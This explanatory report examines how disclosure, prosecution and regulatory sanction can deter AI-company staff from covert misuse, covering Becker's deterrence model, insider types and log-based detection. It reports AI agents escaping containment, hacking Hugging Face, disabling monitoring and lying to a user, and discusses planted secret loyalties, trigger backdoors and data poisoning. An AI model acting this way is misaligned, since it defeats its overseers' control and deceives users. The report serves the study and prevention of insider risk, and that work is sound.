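# Deterring covert misuse of AI systems by developers' own staff: public disclosure, prosecution and regulatory sanction

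## What is covert misuse by an AI developer's staff?

Covert misuse occurs when an insider secretly uses or alters an AI system, or their access to it, for purposes that the company or its users have not agreed to. An insider is any employee, contractor or executive whose job at a company that builds large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, gives them legitimate access to things the public never sees. These include unreleased models, the instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, users' conversations and research plans.

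Misuse is covert if it is hidden from either the company or its users. An engineer who slips a change past colleagues deceives the company. A chief executive who orders the same change may deceive nobody inside the company, but the users still don't know about it, so this is also covert misuse. The definition excludes honest mistakes, however much damage they do, and anything the company announces openly, however unpopular.

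The three main ways to deter such conduct are to tell the public about it, prosecute the insider, and get a regulator to sanction the insider or the company. How well each works depends a good deal on who the insider is and what they did.

### Four kinds of misuse

1. An insider can alter a model, or alter its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and that users usually do not see. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an unauthorised edit of this kind when its chatbot Grok began giving political answers that nobody had asked for.
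2. An insider can turn a powerful internal model to private ends. The public example is a modest one. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device, used an AI tool meant for employees to look up documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In the graver version someone uses an unreleased model to mount a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Researchers describe that as a scenario, and do not point to a case.
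3. An insider can exploit access to user data. Picture a support engineer who reads the conversations of a former partner. The engineer is invented, but the conversations exist: Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher whom SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, called them "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", full of medical fears and relationship problems. (Her own worry was advertising, not prying staff.)
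4. An insider can take company secrets or trade on them. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, sites where people bet on future events, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays from a WIRED report.

In practice these overlap, because one person with a staff account may be able to reach the model, the users' data and the company's plans in the same afternoon. The main things staff could take are model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), source code and customer data. OpenAI reassured people that it had no sign Alfozan had taken any of these, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026).

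Researchers who write about insiders at AI companies mostly have in mind a narrower class of misuse. The fullest treatment is *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It lists three principal harms: sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a bioweapon or a large cyberattack, and theft of the weights. The guide is about catastrophe, so it leaves out snooping on users and betting on company news. These still matter for deterrence, because serious offenders have little to fear from a company that never catches petty ones.

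### Why insiders have the opportunity

Any firm with a customer database employs people who could abuse it. AI developers have an extra difficulty because their most capable product usually exists inside the company before its release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that develops it.

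The length of this private lead varies. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5, though the model may have been in use inside OpenAI for longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. For those six weeks, an Anthropic employee with access had a tool for breaking into software that nearly all the defenders of that software lacked.

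Some insiders can also use a helpful-only model, a version without the refusals and filters that developers add to their public models to block dangerous requests. Developers have good reasons to keep one. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology, where refusals would have hidden the effect being measured. But the same snapshot will help a malicious employee with requests that the public version blocks. Delaney and colleagues think this adds substantially to the potential for misuse, and they want companies to tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use such versions.

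Outsiders see little of this. Apollo and IAPS both quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Outside researchers never get to test a model that a company never releases. Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that companies run internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but acknowledge that no public evidence confirms or refutes this. Some of the secrecy is sensible. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing who has access and what the monitoring looks for would help the next malicious insider.

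Accounts conflict on how much an ordinary OpenAI employee can see. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in a single repository. The volume of code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches) can now sift through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

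### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues assess how dangerous this access is using a scheme from forthcoming work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Under this scheme, an insider does harm only when they have the means, motive and opportunity at the same time.

The means are the insider's own skills plus whatever the internal model adds. If the unreleased model is barely better than public ones, the insider gains little from it. Motive is whether the person is inclined to cause harm, and a company can offer its background checks, its record of security violations and the strength of its deterrence as evidence. Opportunity is whether the person could do it undetected, given the access controls, the logs, and any rule that several people must approve a sensitive operation.

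The scheme is meant for writing safety cases, that is, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. A company could in principle rest its case on any one factor, since the absence of one breaks the chain. Arguments from missing means will not last, though, because models keep improving. Arguments from missing opportunity last longer if the company keeps attacking its own controls to see whether they hold, but researchers need access to do their jobs, so the opportunity never shrinks to nothing. That leaves motive, and this is where the threat of exposure or punishment has its effect. (Monitoring counts twice. A log that blocks nothing still changes the odds of getting caught.)

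Delaney and colleagues think that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk of staff with bad motives, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. They cite a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic admitted that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a disposition deliberately built into a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests. It is secret because operators, auditors and users have not been told about it. If a developer discloses in its published rules that its model favours certain interests, customers and critics can at least object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the beneficiary the principal, who might be a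 hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. Unlike ordinary theft, a secret loyalty continues to provide a benefit after the insider has left the company.

Whether anyone can do this yet depends on how demanding a definition one uses. The conference paper reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that these loyalties get past black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs. The assessment in IAPS's *AI Integrity* seems less alarming. It ranks covert alterations by sophistication. The least sophisticated is a systematic political slant, which standard evaluations catch fairly easily. Next are backdoors, in which a trigger phrase switches on bad behaviour, and these are already feasible. The most sophisticated is a model that schemes for its principal across a wide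 range of situations without a trigger. The institute judges that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this.

The two positions are compatible, because the conference paper's definition requires only that a model's outputs or actions advance the principal's interests, while IAPS reserves "sophisticated secret loyalties" for autonomous scheming. But the reassurance about agency is now less convincing. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The agents were not acting out of loyalty to anyone, but a secretly loyal model would need similar abilities.

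A model can also favour someone even if nobody has tampered with it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests on eight frontier models in the role of a subordinate advising on an investment, where the chief executive's pay had no direct bearing on the investment's merits. The reporting relationship was enough to bias the models' recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests, even though the models were not instructed to favour the supervisor, and they often presented the result as objective business advice. Secret loyalties are therefore harder to punish, because a model's bias towards a supervisor does not by itself prove tampering.

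### Four types of misuser

Insiders want different things, and a threat that stops one may leave another indifferent.

The opportunist wants money, and OpenAI's prediction-market bettor fits the description. Prediction markets are partly responsible for the temptation, since they have actively courted people with inside information, as Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out. The opportunist has a well-paid job to lose and presumably knows it, so this type ought to be the easiest of the four to deter, provided the chance of getting caught is real.

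A person with a grievance or a cause is harder to deter. Someone who wants to hurt the employer may welcome publicity that damages it, and someone who thinks a secret change to a model is morally right may accept being punished for it.

An insider working for a foreign state faces different consequences from the state itself. A table of threat actors in the full paper, *AI Integrity* (2026), lists criminal prosecution for the insider, and diplomatic consequences and potential sanctions for the state. The state can therefore accept losing the insider. The insider may also have another country to return to. In the Alfozan case, which has not yet gone to trial, prosecutors opposed bail because of his weak ties to the United States and his connections in Saudi Arabia, while his lawyer denies that he has any "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi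 OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

The table in *AI Integrity* has no separate row for executives, and its entry for insiders fits them poorly because it describes insiders' resources as limited to individual access and expertise. An executive can tell subordinates to make a covert change, and may also have authority over the people who would investigate it and a say in whether the company tells anyone. Dismissal, the most readily available sanction for other staff, is a much weaker deterrent when the offender decides who is dismissed.

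Real people will mix these types. A foreign recruiter can offer a salary as easily as an appeal to patriotism.

### Two things that covert misuse is not

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. From the outside this can look like taking secrets, because in both cases information leaves the company without its permission, but the two differ in who receives the information and why.

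OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to distinguish misuse from legitimate disclosure. The company said that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." They said that this was a pretext. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI has not published details, so outsiders cannot determine which account is right. Penalties harsh enough to deter theft will also deter whistleblowing, and the three warned that their firings were already having a chilling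 effect on former colleagues.

AI agents that break rules on their own are the other source of confusion. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped their containment environment during tests. The agents then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models, in search of information that would help them finish a task, the Associated Press reports. This would be a clear case of insider crime if an employee had done it, but no employee chose it, and the agents had no career or liberty to lose. Delaney and colleagues accordingly distinguish autonomous misbehaviour by AI from insider threats, and *AI Integrity* lists retraining, modification or decommissioning as the consequences for a misaligned AI that is caught. These measures are repairs, and whether the prospect of them would change a model's behaviour is a separate question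 from whether the prospect of prison changes an engineer's.

A model that acts on a secret loyalty is the borderline case. The model does the harm, perhaps years later and without further orders, but this counts as covert misuse because a person put the loyalty there, and that person can be deterred.

### Whom each response acts on

Public disclosure mainly affects the company, which has customers and a reputation to lose. It affects the insider only if somebody publishes their name, and OpenAI did not name its employee who placed bets. Prosecution targets the person. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the charge is against the engineer, and OpenAI appears only as the location. Regulatory sanction, usually a fine or a consent order (a settlement that binds a company to stated duties, with penalties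 for breach), mostly affects the company, and affects an individual only where the law lets the regulator pursue one.

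## What makes a sanction deter?

A sanction deters when an insider considering misuse expects to lose more than they gain from it. The economist Gary Becker formalized this idea in 1968. Researchers have since tested the parts of his model, mostly in studies of street crime and less often in studies of office staff.

### Becker's model

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974 reprint), Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. He doesn't need a special theory of the criminal mind, because in his account offenders have the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

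In his notation, Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. The expected utility of offending is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the person places on a given income. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. If honest work would bring in nothing extra, such a person offends whenever the gain Y is larger than pf, the expected sanction.

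Staff at an AI company can lose their jobs once misuse is detected, but they go to prison only if they are also convicted. In an illustrative case with invented figures, an insider can make $500,000 by secretly misusing an internal model, and the company has a 5% chance of finding out. If it does, the insider is dismissed and loses $2 million in unvested shares (shares promised but not yet handed over). The insider then faces a 20% chance of a criminal conviction, which they would pay $5 million to avoid.

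| Change | Calculation ($ million) | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × (2 + 0.2 × 5) | $150,000 |
| Criminal penalty doubles | 0.05 × (2 + 0.2 × 10) | $200,000 |
| Conviction always follows detection | 0.05 × (2 + 1 × 5) | $350,000 |
| Detection rises to 20% | 0.2 × (2 + 0.2 × 5) | $600,000 |

Only the rise in detection takes the expected sanction above the $500,000 gain. The comparison is a little unfair, since it quadruples detection and only doubles the criminal penalty. Doubling detection to 10% would give an expected sanction of $300,000, which is too low to deter this insider. But higher detection raises the expected loss from both the shares and the criminal penalty, whereas a tougher sentence raises only the part that depends on a conviction. To deter this insider by sentencing alone, the conviction would have to be worth $40 million to avoid, eight times the starting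 figure, while detection alone would have to rise only to about 17%.

Two-thirds of the original $150,000 comes from the lost shares. Someone who has already cashed in their shares and is about to resign faces an expected sanction of just $50,000. Even with detection at 20% the figure is $200,000, and the insider goes ahead. Prosecution matters much more for people like this, because the company has little left to take from them. (The example also omits damage to reputation and future salary, which for some engineers might exceed everything in the table.)

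In Becker's model, whether certainty or severity deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If the offender is indifferent to risk, doubling the probability of conviction has the same effect as doubling the punishment. A rare but ruinous penalty deters people who dislike risk more than a frequent mild one does, while the frequent mild penalty is the stronger deterrent for people who like risk. So if offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, Becker infers that they must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Well-paid engineers may not like risk in this way.

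The model also implies, awkwardly, that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely severely, because catching people costs money. Becker notes that English-speaking countries leaned this way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when capture was unlikely and punishment was severe.

### The evidence on certainty and severity

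Later research gives little support to that policy. Daniel Nagin, a professor of public policy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University who has reviewed the evidence several times, concludes in *Deterrence* that certainty works better than severity. By certainty he means the chance that the police catch the offender. Punishment also requires that prosecutors bring a case and that a court convicts and imposes a penalty, but almost all the good evidence is about the chance of being caught. In the example above, the research therefore supports raising the 5% but offers little evidence about raising the 20%.

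*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Department of Justice's research arm, NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." It condenses an earlier essay by Nagin, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. Nagin's claim is partly about the quality of the evidence, which he finds far more convincing and consistent for the certainty of being caught than for the severity of punishment.

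Nagin sets aside many studies from the 1960s and 1970s that compared crime rates across US states with the share of crimes that led to prison and the time prisoners served. Becker relied on state comparisons for his claim that the certainty of punishment had a larger effect than its severity. Nagin objects that these studies cannot separate deterrence from the effect of keeping prisoners off the streets, or show whether punishment was changing crime or crime was changing punishment.

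He puts more weight on a handful of studies that exploit a sharp change in the threat:

- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others whom courts had tried for a second strike but convicted of something lesser. Arrests were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence, though the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.
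- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, which meant much longer sentences. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect on gun homicide.
- Offenders in Florida face adult courts from the age of 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at that birthday and found a tiny one, nowhere near statistical significance.
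- Randi Hjalmarsson used survey data on young men in the United States. When they reached adulthood in the eyes of the law, their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour.

In Nagin's view, increasing the severity of a penalty has diminishing returns. Introducing a modest penalty where there was none has a deterrent effect, but lengthening an already long sentence adds little or no deterrence.

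The evidence on policing is stronger. In the Mall area of Washington, DC, crime fell during high terrorism alerts, when police presence may have risen by half. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at places with a lot of crime, and total calls to police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. In most later trials, such patrols also reduced crime without pushing it into neighbouring streets.

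Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops people from taking an opportunity to commit a crime. He finds much less evidence that they deter by solving crimes afterwards, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest very much. If this carries over to AI companies, requiring a colleague to approve each change to a system prompt should deter misuse more than a skilled forensic investigation a month later, or a prosecution, which also comes after the misuse.

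Research on deterrence may not fully apply to covert misuse of AI, because most of it concerns robbery, drugs and guns. Nagin notes that when German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. Covert misuse resembles fraud more than robbery. But the Danish case doesn't show that fraudsters ignore the risk of detection, because they probably worried less about the police than about auditors and suspicious colleagues, who were still there.

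Nagin also suggests why detection might matter so much more than the sentence. An arrest alone can make someone lose the respect of friends and family, and their economic standing, whatever the outcome in court. These informal losses may be far larger than the formal penalties. AI research is a small community in which people know each other's work, so exposure could do an insider serious harm even without criminal charges.

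### Employees who break security rules

Researchers in information systems have studied a group much closer to AI staff, employees who break their company's computer-security rules. They nearly always use surveys. In some, employees report their own conduct. In others, respondents read about a fictional employee who breaks a rule and say how likely they would be to do the same. Respondents also rate how likely and how severe they think the punishment would be.

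A meta-analysis of 35 studies of office workers, with 10,547 observations, found that obeying the rules had a correlation of 0.33 with the perceived certainty of formal sanctions such as dismissal, and 0.29 with their perceived severity. Squaring these figures suggests that certainty accounts for about 11% of the variation in behaviour and severity for about 8%. The margins of error overlap, so certainty is at most slightly more strongly related to compliance than severity is. Results of individual studies ranged from a zero or slightly negative correlation to a strong positive one.

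Severity correlated more strongly with behaviour when the misconduct was deliberate. The correlation was 0.24 for things like failing to log out of a workstation and 0.40 for acts that were at least partly malicious, such as stealing confidential price data. This complicates applying Nagin's conclusion directly to AI companies, because covert misuse is deliberate by definition. But the malicious category consisted mostly of borderline cases, and all these figures are correlations between questionnaire answers. A conscientious employee may obey the rules and also assume that the company catches rule-breakers, without the assumption causing the obedience.

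Sanctions also compete with other influences on behaviour. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, tested a model on employees from 48 countries at one multinational. The model includes formal sanctions, informal sanctions (the disapproval of people who matter to the employee), shame, moral belief and the excuses people make to themselves.

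Some criminologists regard shame as a sanction that people impose on themselves. In Becker's terms it would be an unusual one, because it needs no detection, so an insider who feels it bears the full punishment every time. But it works only on people who think what they are doing is wrong, and excuses can remove that feeling.

Criminologists call these excuses techniques of neutralisation. Gresham Sykes and David Matza identified five in 1957: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, denying that there was a real victim, condemning the people who condemn you, and appealing to a higher loyalty. An engineer at an AI company who reads users' conversations might tell himself that no user will ever know, and one who alters a model's answers on a political topic might say that the original answers were biased.

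Even heavy penalties may not eliminate such excuses. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) studied future auditors, who know they can lose their licence and their career for falsifying an audit. The researchers gave them a scenario in which an auditor changes working papers to hide a security problem in a client's accounting system. The threat of sanctions reduced their stated willingness to do the same. But denial of responsibility, for example by arguing that a supervisor had applied pressure, persisted as an excuse even at this level of severity.

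These were statements of intention by people at the start of their careers, and practising auditors with mortgages and demanding clients might behave worse or better. Still, the finding is relevant to misuse that an executive orders, because the engineer who carries out the order can claim to have been following instructions. A company could try to remove this excuse in advance by telling staff that an instruction from above will not protect them, but this is only credible if the person giving the instruction doesn't also decide who gets punished.

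### Where fines and prison lose their force

Becker's economic argument for fines is that they cost society almost nothing, because the offender's loss is somebody else's revenue, while prisons require spending on guards and buildings.

Nobody can pay more than they have. If a court fines an engineer $40 million, the amount that the worked example required, and the engineer owns $3 million, the remaining $37 million deters nothing unless something worse happens to people who don't pay. Nagin describes a randomised trial in which Weisburd and colleagues tried different ways of collecting overdue court fines. An imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short, a result they called "the miracle of the cells". The trial was about collecting debts, so it isn't direct evidence on preventing crime, but it suggests that a fine's deterrent effect depends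 on the threat behind it.

A fine also loses its deterrent effect if the employer pays it. If a regulator fines an executive $1 million and the company reimburses the money, the executive faces only the other consequences, and a company willing to reimburse someone is unlikely to dismiss them.

A fine on the company affects the insider only indirectly. The company might respond by dismissing people, taking back shares, or spending more on monitoring. Monitoring would be the most useful of these, because it raises everyone's chance of being caught. But a company that expects a heavy fine for each incident it discovers has a reason not to look hard, unless the penalty for failing to look is even heavier.

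The threat of prison should deter highly paid AI staff more than most people. Becker counts the cost of a sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value of the lost freedom, so the same term costs a high earner more. This reasoning applies well to insiders who want money, but poorly to two other kinds of misuser.

Becker's Y includes psychic income as well as cash, so the satisfaction of doing what one believes is right counts as part of the gain. If altering a model is worth the equivalent of $4 million to an insider with a cause, no increase in detection will deter them in the worked example, because the expected cost is only $3 million even when the company is certain to find out.

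Vance and colleagues draw on a philosophical tradition that treats moral belief as overriding other concerns. Their example is a person who thinks it wrong to hack online bank accounts, and so refuses to even if punishment is unlikely and light. Presumably, a person who feels morally bound to act would likewise do so even if punishment is likely and severe.

An agent of a foreign state faces a lower expected sanction. Suppose the state promises to replace the lost shares, and an escape plan reduces the chance of conviction from 20% to 2%. At 5% detection, the expected sanction is then $5,000, and raising detection to 20% increases it to only $20,000. Detection is still useful because it can make the operation fail, and the state itself bears that loss.

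### Telling staff that the company will notice

Deterrence depends on what the insider believes. A monitoring system that nobody knows about may catch people, but it can't deter them. Personnel-security specialists, who protect organisations against insiders, therefore use what they call deterrence communications.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe messages meant to influence the intentions of people who might do harm. (Martin formerly headed CPNI, the British government's protective-security body, now called NPSA.) The messages aim to discourage bad actors from applying for a job and to make would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turn to harmful acts after joining, so warnings during recruitment are not enough, and the company has to keep warning people who already work there.

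At an AI company, such a message might remind staff that the company logs access to model weights and users' conversations, and that somebody reads the logs. It could mention the confidential channel colleagues can use to raise concerns, and describe what happened to the last person who abused their access. It would not need to explain which patterns trigger an alert.

Trinkle and colleagues conclude that messages are likely to reduce misconduct when they make punishment seem more certain and severe, but Martin and Mercer concede that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. AI staff may also be harder to convince than most, because some of them built the logging system and know where its gaps are. If a company exaggerates what it can detect, staff will probably stop believing it the first time they hear that a colleague got away with something.

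The message can also be aimed at hostile outsiders who might try to corrupt an AI system. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading them that the organisation would thwart and expose any attempt. This seems more likely to deter a foreign intelligence service than the threat of a prison term for its recruit.

### The tests for each response

Disclosure, prosecution and regulatory sanction can each be judged by whether they make detection more likely, make the consequences worse for the insider, or bring them sooner.

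On the evidence above, the chance of detection matters most. A response can raise it by funding more monitoring or encouraging colleagues to report what they see, and can lower it by giving companies a reason to keep quiet or frightening off whistleblowers. A higher chance of detection deters staff only if they know about it.

To deter, a sanction has to affect the person making the decision, in a way they mind. A penalty on the company doesn't deter that person unless the company passes some of it on to them, and a penalty on an individual doesn't deter if somebody else bears it. Increasing an already severe penalty may achieve very little.

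Speed has the weakest evidence. Nagin says researchers have studied it far less, partly because it is hard to measure, and the theory is ambiguous: people like to put off paying a fine, but may prefer to get a prison term over with. In the meta-analysis of employees, speed had the lowest correlation with behaviour, 0.22, from only four studies. Delay also has little effect in the worked example. If the conviction comes five years later and the insider discounts the future by 20% a year, avoiding it is worth about $2 million today, and the expected sanction falls from $150,000 to $120,000. The drop is small because most of the expected sanction comes from dismissal, which can happen the same week.

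Quick detection is more valuable than quick punishment because it reduces what an insider gains from the misuse. An insider who covertly changes a system prompt gains little if a colleague reverses the change within an hour, whereas a secret loyalty that goes unnoticed for three years benefits its principal throughout that time.

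## How is covert misuse found and proved?

Before anyone can punish an insider, the company has to notice the misuse, identify who was responsible, and gather enough evidence to satisfy whoever imposes the penalty. The 5% chance of finding out in the last section's worked example combines the first two steps. The company might, for example, notice a quarter of all incidents but identify the culprit in only a fifth of those. If better records let it identify the culprit in four-fifths of them, the chance of catching the insider would rise to 20%, the level at which the expected sanction exceeded the insider's gain, even if the company noticed no more incidents.

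### From the first sign to a name

In a hypothetical case, users complain that a chatbot has begun to defend a particular airline whenever someone criticises it. Nobody at the developer remembers asking for this, and the security team wonders whether an employee arranged it.

The quickest check is the record of changes. Software teams keep code in a version-control system, which stores every edit along with the time, the account that made it and the account that approved it. If the company keeps its system prompt there too, investigators can find the sentence about the airline, see which account added it, and restore the old text within minutes. Few other kinds of evidence link odd behaviour so directly to a person's action. But an engineer who edits the prompt on a live server may leave no entry, because the system stores only changes made through it. If the bias came from training, there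 is no sentence to find, because the bias isn't stored in any single one of the model's weights. Investigators would have to go back through the training data. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from.

Access logs record which account opened what, and when. If the misuse leaves the system unchanged, as when a support engineer reads a former partner's conversations or someone runs a private task on a helpful-only model, the log may be the only trace. The court filing against Alfozan, for instance, describes what he looked up with OpenAI's internal AI tool, presumably because the tool kept a record of his searches.

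Logs identify accounts, but investigators need to know who was using them. If four engineers share a login, any of them could be responsible. A thief may also use somebody else's login. In July 2026, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November, three researchers at the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some internal systems, including the main code repository. They told OpenAI, which thanked them. If they had been thieves, the logs might have led investigators to the employees first.

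AI agents create a new version of this problem because they often work with their user's permissions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that swarms of the company's experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. No court has tested that claim, but OpenAI itself reported in October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Investigators must now take seriously an engineer's defence that "my agent did it", and they can answer it only if the company records which actions came from the person and which from the agent.

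Administrators can often edit or delete logs, and at an AI developer the suspect may be an administrator. The usual remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system that the engineering staff cannot change. *AI Integrity* includes tamper-proof logging among its defences and describes all of them as significantly underdeveloped.

Some logs no longer exist when investigators want them, because storage costs money and protecting users' privacy is a good reason to delete records of their conversations early. A log deleted after 90 days is no help against a secret loyalty that surfaces three years later. A company that keeps its records can search them again with better tools. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in late October 2026 that it had replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which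 flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The test favored the monitors, since OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. In July, the company had learned of the attack from the victim, days after it happened.

Even a complete and accurate access log doesn't show why someone opened a message. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says the company told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she once needed the inbox for her work, asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and in September 2026 opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported immediately. The log entry would be the same whether someone opened the message deliberately or by mistake. To tell the difference, investigators would need other records, such as the earlier request to remove access and the prompt report, if the company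 kept them.

### Wide internal access

Logs are most useful when few people have access to the files they cover. If only six people could open a leaked file, investigators have six names to check, but if everyone who can see the company's code could open it, the list may run to hundreds, and nobody's access looks unusual.

This gives extra weight to the complaints about OpenAI in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Besides the shared code repository, the five described research documents on GitHub and Slack that a motivated person could find. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security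 of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed environments) in which researchers stress-test models. They also said that employees often modified these tools and that the company did not always test the changes for security problems.

The staff were mostly worried about outsiders, especially foreign governments. But if employees often alter internal tools and the company doesn't always check the changes, a malicious change can be mistaken for a harmless one.

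The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is in the past. OpenAI says it invests heavily in defending against attacks by insiders and outsiders, has restricted access to sensitive work, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that in August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. A commitment that large suggests OpenAI thought the problem was real.

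### What a model's behaviour can prove

In the airline case, the company can audit the model by asking it thousands of questions and measuring how strongly it favours the airline. The company can also test older versions. If the version from 1 March treats all airlines alike and the version from 15 March does not, the cause was probably introduced between those dates, and investigators can concentrate on that period.

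An audit alone cannot show who caused the behaviour or whether anyone intended it. The airline case has several possible innocent explanations. A new batch of training data might have contained many of the airline's press releases, or an employee might have told the model not to repeat unproven accusations against companies and used this airline to test it.

The cause can also be an outsider with no inside access. *AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. He put malicious text in public code repositories that the developer then used for training, which let users get around the model's safety guardrails. An investigator who assumed that only staff could have done it would have accused the wrong people.

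Deceptive behaviour by an AI model doesn't prove that a person planned it. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, though nobody has suggested that an employee told it to.

Audits can also miss a hidden loyalty altogether, so a clean result doesn't clear anybody.

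Colleagues can supply some of the evidence that audits and logs miss, including evidence of motive, which investigators rarely get any other way. One may remember that an engineer kept complaining about how the chatbot treated the airline, or know that his sister works there. But a colleague may also hold a grudge, or may remember things differently once a rumour is going round, so a suspicion should prompt an inquiry but not be treated as proof.

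### How much proof is enough?

Employers need the least proof to act. Most employment in the United States, including in California, is at will, so a company can dismiss someone without proving anything, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful, such as retaliation. An internal finding that somebody "violated our policies" has to convince only the managers who make the decision.

A company that sues, or a regulator that seeks a civil penalty, normally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on that, but people who do tend to say 90% or more.

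The table shows how the probability that engineer A is guilty in the airline case changes as evidence accumulates. The percentages are invented and start with all four engineers equally likely to be guilty. The last two rows assume that the colleague's story is three times as likely, and the messages 40 times as likely, if A is guilty than if the other remaining engineer is.

| Evidence so far | Chance that A did it | Employer | Civil court | Criminal court |
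|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four engineers share the account that made the edit | 25% | Can suspend all four logins | Claim fails | Acquittal |
| Building records rule out two of them | 50% | Can dismiss A | Claim fails, narrowly | Acquittal |
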